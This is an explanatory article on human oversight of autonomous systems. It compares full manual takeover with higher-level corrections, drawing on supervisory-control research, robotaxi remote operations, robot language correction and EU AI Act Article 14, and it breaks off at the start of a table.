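# How Human Supervisors Override and Correct Autonomous Systems When Their Attention Is Limited

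## What a supervisor does, and the levels at which one can intervene

In supervisory control, a person called the supervisor directs and watches a machine that does the work by itself. The supervisor might be an airline pilot using autopilot, a technician in a power station's control room, or a programmer who has given a task to a software agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of actions on a computer. Job titles and older literature mostly use "operator" instead of "supervisor". An intervention is any human act that changes what the machine is doing or is about to do. An override is an intervention that replaces a decision the machine has already made. In a takeover, the person directly controls the machine's movements or single actions.

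The machine often acts faster than the supervisor can follow, and one supervisor may oversee several machines. Designers therefore have to choose which of the machine's decisions the supervisor can change and how.

A driver steering a car by hand is part of a control loop, watching for drift and correcting it with the wheel. In supervisory control, a computer closes that loop through its own sensors and motors, while a person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives reports. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop of nine experts, gives this as the strict definition. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.

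Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five steps. A person in charge of driverless delivery vehicles would plan which parcels to deliver and by when, instruct the computer, monitor the vehicles and make small adjustments, intervene when the automatic control needs interrupting, and learn from the day to plan better. Adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after some delay, and the supervisor applies the day's lessons to the next plan much later.

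Sheridan and Hennessy argued that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with every fact on the screen. They wanted displays to give the information a decision needs and no more. A supervisor who doubts the automation also spends time checking its low-level functions, whether or not the doubt is justified.

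Four decades later, Sheridan's cycle still fits, with changes. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their own workflows. Instructing had largely merged into planning, because a plan in plain language already serves as the command. Developers watched the agent for a while, then planned another task or, in one case, watched YouTube while they waited. They reviewed the work once it was finished, and if they found a fault, they either told the agent what to change or fixed the code by hand. Participants had seen Sheridan's scheme beforehand, which may have made their diagrams more like it.

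The same team also categorized excerpts from a sample of 30 online discussion threads among developers, finding 127 about redirecting the agent and 40 about manual repair. These counts reflect what developers write about and may be a poor guide to how they spend their time. Waiting also suits code better than traffic because a developer can discard a bad draft, while a collision can't be undone.

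### How much the machine does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes the work left to people as well as reducing it. Their model separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. For example, a delivery vehicle might find obstacles and steer around them without help while a person chooses every detour, a difference that a single label such as "semi-autonomous" would hide.

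It is less clear how well such models predict behaviour in a real control room. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on human information processing may fail to describe what operators of complex systems do. The model is safer to use for discussing designs than for predicting operators' behaviour.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the autonomy of software agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability. This choice determines how the user can intervene. A collaborator can take control of the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent, comment and request changes.

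### Cognitive load and situation awareness

Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds what the person is currently thinking about. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and the survey *Human Mental Workload* reviews more than 40. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* distinguishes mental workload from task load, which is the amount of external work. The same ten alerts in an hour may overwhelm a novice but barely occupy a veteran.

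Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor with good awareness notices a van stopped in the road, understands that its crew is unloading furniture, and expects a queue to form behind it. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identified attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. A bored supervisor can have poor awareness even when their workload is low.

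The usual instrument for measuring load is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people complete during a task or straight afterwards. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it. The person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The person then goes through all 15 possible pairs and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the load. With *r* for a rating and *w* for the number of times the person picked that item, the score is

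Load = (*r*₁*w*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂ + … + *r*₆*w*₆) / 15.

Suppose a supervisor rates mental demand at 80 and picks it five times, rates time pressure at 70 (picked four times), effort at 60 (three), frustration at 40 (two) and performance at 30 (once), and never picks physical demand. Multiplying each rating by its number of picks and adding the products gives 970, and dividing by the 15 picks gives a score of about 65.

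Each such rating covers a whole stretch of work. In the flight-simulator experiment *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, participants completed the questionnaire once after each 20-minute phase. A single rating for that long a period can hide 90 frantic seconds in an otherwise calm phase, and those seconds are what interest anyone studying interventions. Matthews and colleagues (2019) raise a deeper doubt, suggesting that such ratings may capture people's perceptions of themselves and be only loosely connected to brain activity. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on human-computer interaction and found severe problems in how researchers apply workload measures.

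An experimenter can instead add a second, simple task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job has used up the supervisor's spare attention. But the extra task adds to the workload, and it competes only for the faculties it uses, so a light-spotting test may fail to detect the strain on a supervisor trying to remember which of six vehicles reported a fault.

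Researchers can record physiological signs of mental load, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, continuously and without interrupting anyone. But these signs are ambiguous, because fear also raises the heart rate and a bright screen shrinks the pupil. According to *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, the sensitivity of each kind of measure can vary with the level of load, and different kinds can give conflicting results for the same person. A claim that a design "reduces load" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

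Performance tends to follow an inverted U as load rises. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people run out of capacity and make more errors when they have too many tasks or the tasks are too hard. Errors also increase when people have too little to do, because they grow bored and less vigilant. *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, a study of one operator guiding a group of ground robots, adds distraction to the risks of low load.

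Supervision is difficult because, within a single shift, the automation may run for hours without incident and then fail on a hard case. By then, long monitoring may already have weakened the supervisor's understanding of the situation.

### The ladder of decisions

Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle turns into a narrow street where a removal van is blocking most of the road. A remote supervisor could intervene at any of four levels of decision.

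The lowest level is movement, where the supervisor takes over the steering and brakes through a remote link and edges past the van. The next level is the manoeuvre. The supervisor tells the vehicle to pass on the left once the oncoming cyclist has gone by, and the vehicle works out the steering and speed. The third level is the plan, where the supervisor might send the vehicle round by a parallel street or move this delivery to the end of the day. The highest level is goals and rules. The supervisor could send the parcel to a locker instead of the doorstep, or set a standing rule, an instruction given in advance that settles a whole class of later decisions, such as "never mount the pavement to pass an obstruction". Interventions at any level above movement are higher-level interventions, which leave the execution to the machine.

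The demands differ a good deal from rung to rung. The times below are rough orders of magnitude for a vehicle in a city.

| Level of decision | Time | Information | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Fractions of a second for each correction | Live view of the surroundings, speed, distances, response of the brakes and steering | Continuous and undivided until the takeover ends |
| Manoeuvre | Seconds | Width of the gap, likely movements of people and vehicles nearby, local traffic law | Full attention for one short decision |
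| Plan | Tens of seconds to minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely | Map, road closures, remaining stops, battery charge, deadlines | Intermittent, with some room for interruptions |
| Goal or rule | Minutes to days | Wishes of the customer and company, the law, cases in which the rule would go wrong | Careful thought beforehand, little or none when the rule takes effect |

Intervening at a higher level gives the supervisor more time, though the thinking may be harder. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by the planning they require, and it puts a driver who takes control to get past a construction site at only the second of six levels. A mistake at a higher level can also affect many vehicles rather than one, because a bad rule, unlike bad steering, misdirects every vehicle that follows it. And a higher-level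 intervention works only if the machine is competent at the levels below. If the vehicle has misjudged the width of a gap, telling it to pass on the left will not stop it from scraping its mirrors.

The ladder draws on earlier work in industrial control. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) describes a plant as a hierarchy that runs from physical equipment up to the purposes it serves. For a function at any level, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means of achieving it. Rasmussen and Goodstein argued that choosing the level at which to tackle a serious disturbance is an important decision. They argued that operators should usually start at the top, by considering whether to put the plant into a safer state, then look for other equipment that could do the job, and only then look for the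 broken part. By the same logic, the delivery supervisor would check whether the stationary vehicle endangers anyone before dealing with the parcel.

Rasmussen and Goodstein saw two obstacles to human intervention in such plants. First, some events unfold too quickly or have consequences too serious for designers to leave control to people, so they plan the response in advance and automate it. Second, an operator who is considering overriding an interlock, a safeguard that blocks a dangerous action, needs to know why designers chose the equipment, but engineering manuals seldom explain this and describe only how the equipment behaves.

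### What supervisors of unmanned vehicles watch for

*Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) provides some evidence on what the job involves in practice, drawn from interviews with 27 experts on unmanned aircraft and boats over four months in 2012. Most had done the work themselves. Twenty-two had operated vehicles, 19 had run sensors and 11 had commanded missions, with some counted in more than one role. An initial group of six helped list the tasks. Thirteen experts from a commercial drone company then divided the tasks between people and automation, and eight Air Force trainers worked through the information a supervisor would need about a detected problem.

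A supervisor's work has four stages: monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. Supervisors monitor the vehicle's health, movements and communications link, the weather and nearby obstacles, the quality of the sensor data, their colleagues' performance and the state of the mission. When they detect a problem, they assess whether they can fix it, how much time remains, and what carrying on would put at risk. Their options include continuing as before, manoeuvring locally, building a new flight path and bringing the vehicle home, which span several levels of intervention. Operators generally aim to keep things acceptable, and step in when something has fallen below that standard or looks likely to.

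Supervisors would like to step in early, but in practice they respond to alerts that give little explanation. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, receive a warning when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. If the aircraft is in a mode that gives priority to speed, it will correct itself and the pilot does not need to act. The same warning appears when someone has left the speed lever in the ground station slightly back to save fuel, and then the aircraft will not recover by itself. Pilots have to search several other displays to tell the two cases apart, so much of the effort of intervening comes before they touch a control.

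Operators had devised their own workarounds, such as writing starting values on the screens with dry-erase markers so that they could see a reading drift. One trainer told the interviewers, "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds". Cook and Smallman concluded that supervisors need trend displays that would let them act before a deviation becomes an emergency.

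The experts classed most existing tasks as done entirely by people. They expected automation to take over much of the detection and assessment for vehicles and sensors in about 20 years. They wanted people to stay more involved at that point in choosing a course of action and commanding missions. This preference is weak evidence about where people are needed, because the interviewers had told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical. The experts' account of the work they already did deserves more weight.

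Designers disagree about the levels at which a supervisor should be able to intervene. Some would keep full manual takeover, so that a person can still control the machine when its steering or decision-making fails. Others would let the supervisor correct manoeuvres, plans and rules, but leave the movements to the machine. A third group would have the machine detect and correct most of its own errors and refer only the problems it cannot resolve to a person.

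## The case for keeping full manual takeover

The argument for keeping full manual takeover starts from the fact that the machine still has to carry out any higher-level intervention. A supervisor who tells a delivery vehicle to pass a removal van on the left relies on the vehicle's cameras, its estimate of the gap and its steering software. If one of these is at fault, the instruction may fail for the same reason the vehicle needed help.

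Full manual takeover lets a supervisor handle failures that a menu of corrections doesn't cover because nobody foresaw them, as long as the vehicle's wheels and brakes still work. Suppose a delivery vehicle's software classifies steam rising from a manhole as a wall. The supervisor can see on the video that it is steam and suggests a path through it, but the software rejects the path because its model of the street shows a wall there. A supervisor with control of the steering and pedals would just drive on. The designers could have added a button for identifying steam, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

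The value of manual takeover depends on how independent it is of the faults that defeat corrections. In a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 faults a year, half of which defeat any correction the supervisor sends, corrections alone leave 500 unresolved. If the supervisor can also drive by hand, and hand driving fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons, only 50 remain. But if a failing power supply has disrupted the software and also cut the video link, takeover fails along with the correction. Supporters of takeover need it to work when corrections fail, even if driving by hand is no better in general, so it should share as few parts as possible with the systems that have broken.

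### Driving robots by hand underground

Some of the best-documented takeovers come from the Subterranean Challenge, a search-and-rescue competition for robots run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, on 23 September 2021, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and mobile phones, on an underground course it had never seen. Only one person per team could supervise the robots. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) described the run of their University of Colorado team, which found 18 objects and came third.

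The team used two wheeled and two four-legged robots, which chose their own routes. The supervisor could send a robot to a point on the map or drive it with a game controller. After launching the robots, the supervisor never used the map points but drove by hand five times, for 18 minutes in all.

| Minute | Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Enter a narrow cave passage | 4 min | Two objects found |
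| 22 | Cross a foggy tunnel | 10 min | Six objects found |
| 35 | Keep a robot from leaving the course | 24 s | A precaution, probably unnecessary |
| 39 | Walk down a flight of stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed |
| 50 | Keep a robot from leaving the course | 21 s | A precaution, probably unnecessary |

The drive through the fog led to the most finds. The robot could not plan a route through it, so the supervisor steered using compressed pictures that arrived once a second, then handed control back and let the robot explore the area beyond. Biggie and colleagues credit the fog drive with six finds and the cave drive with two, although one of their tables swaps the figures. The scoring log fits six for the fog drive, because the team scored six objects between minutes 28 and 39.

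A takeover seemed just as justified on the stairs. The robot's laser scanner had too narrow a vertical view to map stairs from the top, and this model can only descend safely by walking backwards, which the team had not programmed it to do by itself. Manual control avoided both problems but depended on the radio link, which kept dropping out, and the attempt failed.

*Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, a poster by Biggie and Heckman, two members of the same group, covers the same run, so it doesn't add a second case. They credit the cave and fog drives, which took 14 minutes in total, with significantly increasing the area explored. The software had avoided the narrow passage because the risk to a robot was higher there, and the supervisor decided that the risk was worth taking. Sending the robot to a map point beyond the passage would probably not have worked,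 because the same cautious planner would have had to find the route. The run therefore illustrates the independence argument, but Biggie and Heckman concluded that the software might have crossed without help if it had identified the obstruction as fog.

In both successful drives, the supervisor drove working robots where their software would not go. A wheeled robot's hardware failed in minute 37 of the run, and three minutes later a legged robot slipped on a slick rock, fell over and lost track of its position. The supervisor did not drive either of them again. The run therefore supports using takeover to extend what a working robot can do, but it includes no example of takeover rescuing a broken one.

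It is also hard to tell how much the driving itself contributed, because there was no comparison run without it and the robots might have found other objects in those 14 minutes. The supervisor chose to drive when the prospects looked best. While watching the video, they also spotted five of the 18 objects after the robots' detectors had missed them, including two of the six scored between minutes 28 and 39. Some of the points credited to driving therefore also depended on a person watching the video. One run by one well-rehearsed team can show that takeover is sometimes useful, but not how often, or whether another kind of intervention would have worked as well.

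### Who keeps takeover in practice

Most companies running driverless vehicles in the United States have decided against remote takeover. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven of them what their remote staff could do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that nobody can remotely steer, brake or accelerate one of its vehicles. May Mobility and Motional also rule out remote driving by design. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. At the time of its reply, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

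Aurora leaves remote controls out of its lorries partly for security, because an intruder could use them too. Keeping takeover available therefore carries a risk even when nobody needs it. Supporters of takeover would point to a weakness in the alternative, which is to have remote staff suggest a path. Motional's cars will not follow a suggested path if they detect an object in it. This protects against careless suggestions, but a false detection would also block a correct one. When Motional's remote staff can't solve a problem, the company may send someone out to the car.

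Tesla is the exception. It told Markey that its remote staff may drive a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of an awkward position quickly, without waiting for a first responder or field staff.

Tesla's remote operators are less independent of the car's driving system than the argument calls for, because that system has to grant them access. Tesla also checks the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle before the car accepts any commands. These conditions make it less likely that someone will drive a damaged car or drive over a poor connection. But a fault in the driving system could also keep the operator out when direct control would be most valuable.

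Remote driving has also caused some crashes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three that Tesla reported to the US road safety regulator. In July 2025 a car would not move forward, and a remote operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 a remotely driven car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, and in May another hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while the operator was getting it out of a dead-end road. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first two cars each had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

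*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that remote operators had been driving in five Tesla crashes by late November. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but neither company has its remote staff drive, so the comparison reveals little. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff drive, and a successful rescue produces no crash report, so the five crashes could be a large or tiny share of all remote drives. They do show that a person can drive badly even at walking pace, after the software has already stopped the car.

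Outside road transport, some researchers want direct control to remain available as a matter of principle. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) covers power grids, railways and air traffic. In its most automated arrangement, the AI offers a set of simple functions and the operator combines them to do a job, ideally without examining how they work. If the system develops a fault, it must be able to return to a lower level of automation where people can intervene "with the finest granularity of control".

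Leyli-abadi and colleagues proposed this design but did not test it. They applied their framework to GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. Operators using GridOptions still decide on each action and carry it out themselves, so it provides no evidence about how well people would cope if they suddenly had to take over a fully automated grid.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

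European law lends some support to keeping takeover but does not settle the matter. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it and interpret its output correctly. These requirements apply only so far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

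A supervisor can do each of these things without driving. Suppose an AI system proposes a new route for a delivery vehicle. The supervisor disregards the proposal by keeping the old route, overrides it by choosing a third route, and reverses it by calling the vehicle back after it has set off. Pressing the stop button makes the vehicle pull over. The machine still steers in every case, and after a stop the vehicle may still be blocking the same street. Manual takeover would meet the duty to let people intervene, but a provider could probably also meet it with higher-level corrections and a stop button.

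Stopping an AI system is closer to taking over from it when the work has to continue. If operators switch off a system that balances supply and demand on a power grid, a simpler controller or the people in the control room must balance the grid instead. The usefulness of a stop button then depends on how well they can do that.

Article 14 also covers fewer systems than its wording suggests. It applies, for example, to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, but not directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own EU safety legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI for those vehicles.

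The duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

### What a takeover needs

A person driving a machine remotely needs a live view of its surroundings, and how good that view has to be depends on the machine. One picture a second was enough to guide a walking robot through fog, because the robot could safely stand still between commands. That rate would be useless in moving traffic. Biggie and colleagues had not planned to send video at all. They added it during the final when they noticed spare capacity on their network, and it made up about two-fifths of all the data they transmitted. They concluded that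 predicting every capability a mission will need is impractical. This supports keeping a general-purpose remedy such as takeover, though the remedy worked here only because the network happened to have room for the video.

The link has to be fast as well as reliable. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 4 metres at 30 mph, which is one reason to cap the speed.

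The supervisor also needs practice. The Colorado team rehearsed full missions in a mine, a university building and a car park, partly to get its supervisor used to the stress. Tesla gives its remote staff classroom and behind-the-wheel training and has them work through simulated cases. Regular use is harder to provide than training, because people need to drive less often as the automation improves. A supervisor who rarely drives may lose the skill or take too long to understand what is happening.

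Finally, manual takeover only works if a person can drive the machine by hand. A supervisor steering a four-legged robot sets its speed and direction, while the robot's software places its feet and keeps it upright. Even "full" manual control of such a robot depends on a good deal of automation, and it won't help if the walking software fails.

Manual takeover has traditionally been easy in road vehicles, because anyone who could drive could get in and move one. But on 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the US road safety regulator's notice opening an inquiry into how Tesla certified the vehicle. A police officer who finds a Cybercab blocking a fire engine can't simply get in and drive it away.

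## The case for correcting decisions and leaving the movements to the machine

A vehicle without a steering wheel can still take instructions, and many designers think instructions are the better way to intervene even when there is a wheel. They argue that people judge context well but carry out movements slowly, so a supervisor should change the machine's decisions and leave the steering and braking to it. Supporters of this view include researchers who study how people delegate work to machines, most companies that run driverless vehicles, and the computer scientists Albrecht Schmidt and Thomas Herrmann, who proposed "intervention interfaces" for automated systems in 2017.

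Schmidt and Herrmann use parking as an example. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann puts the interval between a driver's corrections at 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a minute of parking by hand takes 120 to 600 corrections. A car with automatic parking makes these corrections itself. It may lack the information that the bare earth ahead is there to water a tree, but the driver only needs to supply that one fact.

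The argument is stronger when one person supervises several machines. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) reported in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that each drone then flying over Afghanistan was said to need four or five controllers. They thought no one had enough attention to steer several aircraft at once by joystick.

The other half of the argument assumes that people are better judges of context. Herrmann attributes this assumption to human-centred AI, specifically for situations that are ambiguous or where information is missing. It is probably true of some decisions and false of others, and it will hold for fewer decisions as machines improve.

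### Calling a play

In American football, the quarterback calls a named play. The other players know what the play requires of them and work out their own moves. Miller and colleagues built an interface for combat drones on the same principle and called it Playbook. Miller later worked on it with Raja Parasuraman, who helped develop the four-function model of automation.

The supervisor first chooses one of three types of mission, such as "airfield denial", an attack that stops an enemy from using an airfield. Playbook contains a task model, a tree of tasks and subtasks that the supervisor and the planning software both use. In this tree, airfield denial consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include suppressing the air defences. The supervisor then must mark four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.

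Everything after that is optional. The supervisor can choose particular aircraft, have them fly in formation or add points along the route, and can stop at any time by pressing "Finish Plan". The planner keeps the supervisor's choices and fills in the rest. It checks whether the aircraft have the resources to complete the plan. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, for example, it reports that it can't produce a workable plan. It can also grey out options that earlier choices have ruled out. During the flight, another program adjusts the plan from moment to moment, and ordinary control software moves the aircraft.

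Miller writes in *Delegation Architectures* that, in the extreme case, five selections are enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. But a short command leaves more to the machine. A pilot who tells an unmanned wingman to "reconnoitre" an area also lets it choose any path and speed. Keeping it behind a ridge takes another instruction and more time. Specifying everything would be pointless, though. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets the wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, which would be out of date before take-off.

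Miller distinguishes five things a supervisor can hand over: a goal, a plan, a list of things to avoid, a list of things to include, and a set of priorities. The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a supervisor tells a delivery vehicle to take the parallel street, and that street turns out to be blocked too. A vehicle given a plan must follow it or report that it can't, while one given a goal, such as delivering the parcel by six o'clock, may look for a third route without asking.

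Playbook was a proof of concept when Miller described it. The combat-drone prototype planned missions on the ground, and using it in flight raised new problems. For example, if the supervisor gives a circling drone a mission that begins with take-off, the software has to recognise that this step is complete. Miller had not yet rigorously tested whether the design improved people's performance. He also warned that delegating to a poorly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves.

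### Answering the vehicle's questions

With Playbook, the supervisor starts the exchange, whereas in remote assistance the vehicle usually starts it by sending a request to remote staff. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes this process for the company's robotaxis.

Suppose a car reaches a building site where unusually arranged cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car sends a closed question asking which lane the cones close. A member of staff looks at live pictures from the car's cameras and a 3D model of what it has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. The car treats the answer as one more piece of evidence and plans its own path. It keeps analysing the scene while it waits, so it may move off before anyone replies.

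For harder cases, staff can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. Waymo gives an example similar to the case of the removal van, in which a car in a narrow, blocked street has to make way for a truck. Waymo's cars don't normally drive over private driveways, but staff can guide the car to make more room than it would by itself. The car checks any proposal and can still stop. If it can't set off again, a roadside crew collects it.

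Other companies describe the job in similar terms. Senator Markey's office found that remote staff give approvals or clarifications when a vehicle meets a confusing situation. In its published reply to the office, Aurora said that its specialists support a driverless lorry if it requests help.

A half-second delay would seriously handicap a remote driver, but it hardly matters to someone answering a question about cones. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the return journey takes as long, someone abroad would see the effect of a command about half a second after sending it. Staff also don't watch particular cars continuously. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

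A system that relies on the vehicle to ask for help can fail when the car misreads the cones with high confidence, because nothing prompts a request. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argued that the incident in its headline exposed the limits of such systems when a vehicle, or the public, urgently needs someone to intervene.

Requests can also arrive all at once. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco. In one day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and their requests formed a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

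Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park. It then began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Staff had been answering the same question one car at a time, and the update was meant to let people decide once for the whole fleet. The cars controlled their own movements throughout.

### Correcting a robot in words

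Two research projects from 2024 let people correct a robot's next small step by typing or speaking. Both split the robot's control policy (the learned function that turns what it senses into what it does) into two layers. The upper layer produces a short instruction in ordinary language based on the scene, and the lower layer turns that instruction into movement.

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, built such a policy at Google DeepMind and Stanford. With *g* for the task, *o* for what the camera shows, *z* for the short instruction and *a* for the movement, the policy is

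π(*a*, *z* | *o*, *g*) = π_h(*z* | *o*, *g*) × π_l(*a* | *o*, *g*, *z*).

The first factor is the upper layer's probability of choosing an instruction, given the scene and the task. The second is the lower layer's probability of choosing a movement, given the scene, the task and that instruction. When a person intervenes, their words replace the instruction *z*, and the lower layer chooses movements as before.

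Suppose the robot is reaching for a drinks can and starts to close its gripper too early. The person presses a key to enter correction mode and types "move arm forward". The lower layer works out the direction and speed from the scene. In the experiments, the same phrase made the arm tilt slightly to grasp a napkin and angle downwards to avoid hitting a cereal dispenser, without the person having to specify either adjustment. At regular intervals, the system prompts the person to continue the correction, change it or hand control back.

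Belkhale and colleagues tested the robot on eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, with ten attempts at each. Working alone, it succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for RT-2, an earlier Google model that goes straight from the task to the movement. When a person corrected the instructions during the task, the robot succeeded almost every time. This suggests that the lower layer could usually make the right movements, but the upper layer had been giving it the wrong instructions.

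The team also retrained each model on 30 corrected runs per task. People had typed the corrections for RT-H, and had driven the arm by hand with virtual-reality controls for RT-2. RT-H improved, while RT-2 fell from 25% to 13% and finished about 50 percentage points behind. Belkhale and colleagues suspected that the hand-driven movements were too unlike those in the original training data, whereas a typed correction still produces the robot's own kind of movement. But the two models started from different levels, and the team retrained them only once, on little data. The result therefore supports typed corrections in this setting but is weak evidence about hand-driven corrections in general.

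In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), people with no background in computing or robotics corrected a two-armed robot by speaking to it. The robot's upper layer issued an instruction about every four seconds. A person temporarily overrode that layer by saying "stop" and then something like "move to the left".

The robot had to pack three objects into a small plastic bag, make a bag of trail mix, and wipe sticky sweets off a plate. Spoken corrections raised success at the various stages by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining on the recorded corrections, the robot also did better without spoken corrections, and its upper layer began to issue its own, such as an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying again.

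The bag-packing task also shows the limits of this approach. Without corrections, the robot packed one object in 65% of its 20 trials, two objects in 20%, and all three in none. Corrections raised the success rate by at most 50 percentage points at any stage, so even with them the robot failed to pack the full bag at least half the time. Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress required a better lower layer.

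In another comparison, Shi and colleagues replaced the upper layer with a fixed script containing the best sequence of instructions they had seen. Success was up to 30 points lower than with the uncorrected robot, because the script could not react to mistakes. Even with a good initial plan, either the machine or a person has to keep revising the next step in a task like this.

The success rates are for robots and models from 2024. The upper layer that performed badly in one of Shi's tests was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that much stronger models have since replaced. But a newer robot of this kind would still depend on its lower layer.

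### Changing a threshold, a fact or a permission

Supervisors can also change the inputs to a decision instead of the decision itself. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) worked with emergency services to devise several ways of doing this for drones that search rivers for people in difficulty.

When a drone finds someone in the water, it decides whether to call another drone to bring a flotation device. It compares how long the device and the rescue boat would each take to arrive. A firefighter who knows that the boat has been delayed can correct the arrival time the drone uses. Firefighters can also point out places where a river tends to trap people, and the drones will search there first, flying lower or more slowly to get better pictures.

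Permissions work the same way. A drone normally flies home when its battery runs low, but a supervisor can forbid this during a critical task. In bad weather, which the drone's image recognition may not have been trained to handle, the supervisor can require a person to confirm a sighting before the drone follows the suspected victim. These are design scenarios, so they show what supervisors might want to change but not how well they would do it under pressure.

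Miller described an interface that lets commanders set priorities in advance, as standing rules for sharing scarce capacity on a battlefield communications network. A commander might give all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but give 0.8 to a reconnaissance team's requests for weather data from a particular satellite. The software checks the most specific rules first and uses the first one that matches. Commanders at different ranks can disagree, so each one also chooses how to combine their value with the value from below. If a junior officer's rule gives a request 0.9, the next officer up replaces that with 0.5, and a third officer above them assigns 0.7 and chooses to average, the request gets 0.6.

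Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly, only for temporary changes, and calls a lasting change a "reconfiguration". His taxonomy sorts interventions into six levels by how much mental effort they take to plan. It covers machines that act continuously, such as cars, and systems that decide one case at a time, such as software that orders stock for a warehouse.

| Level | What the person does | Continuous control | Case-by-case decisions |
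|---|---|---|---|
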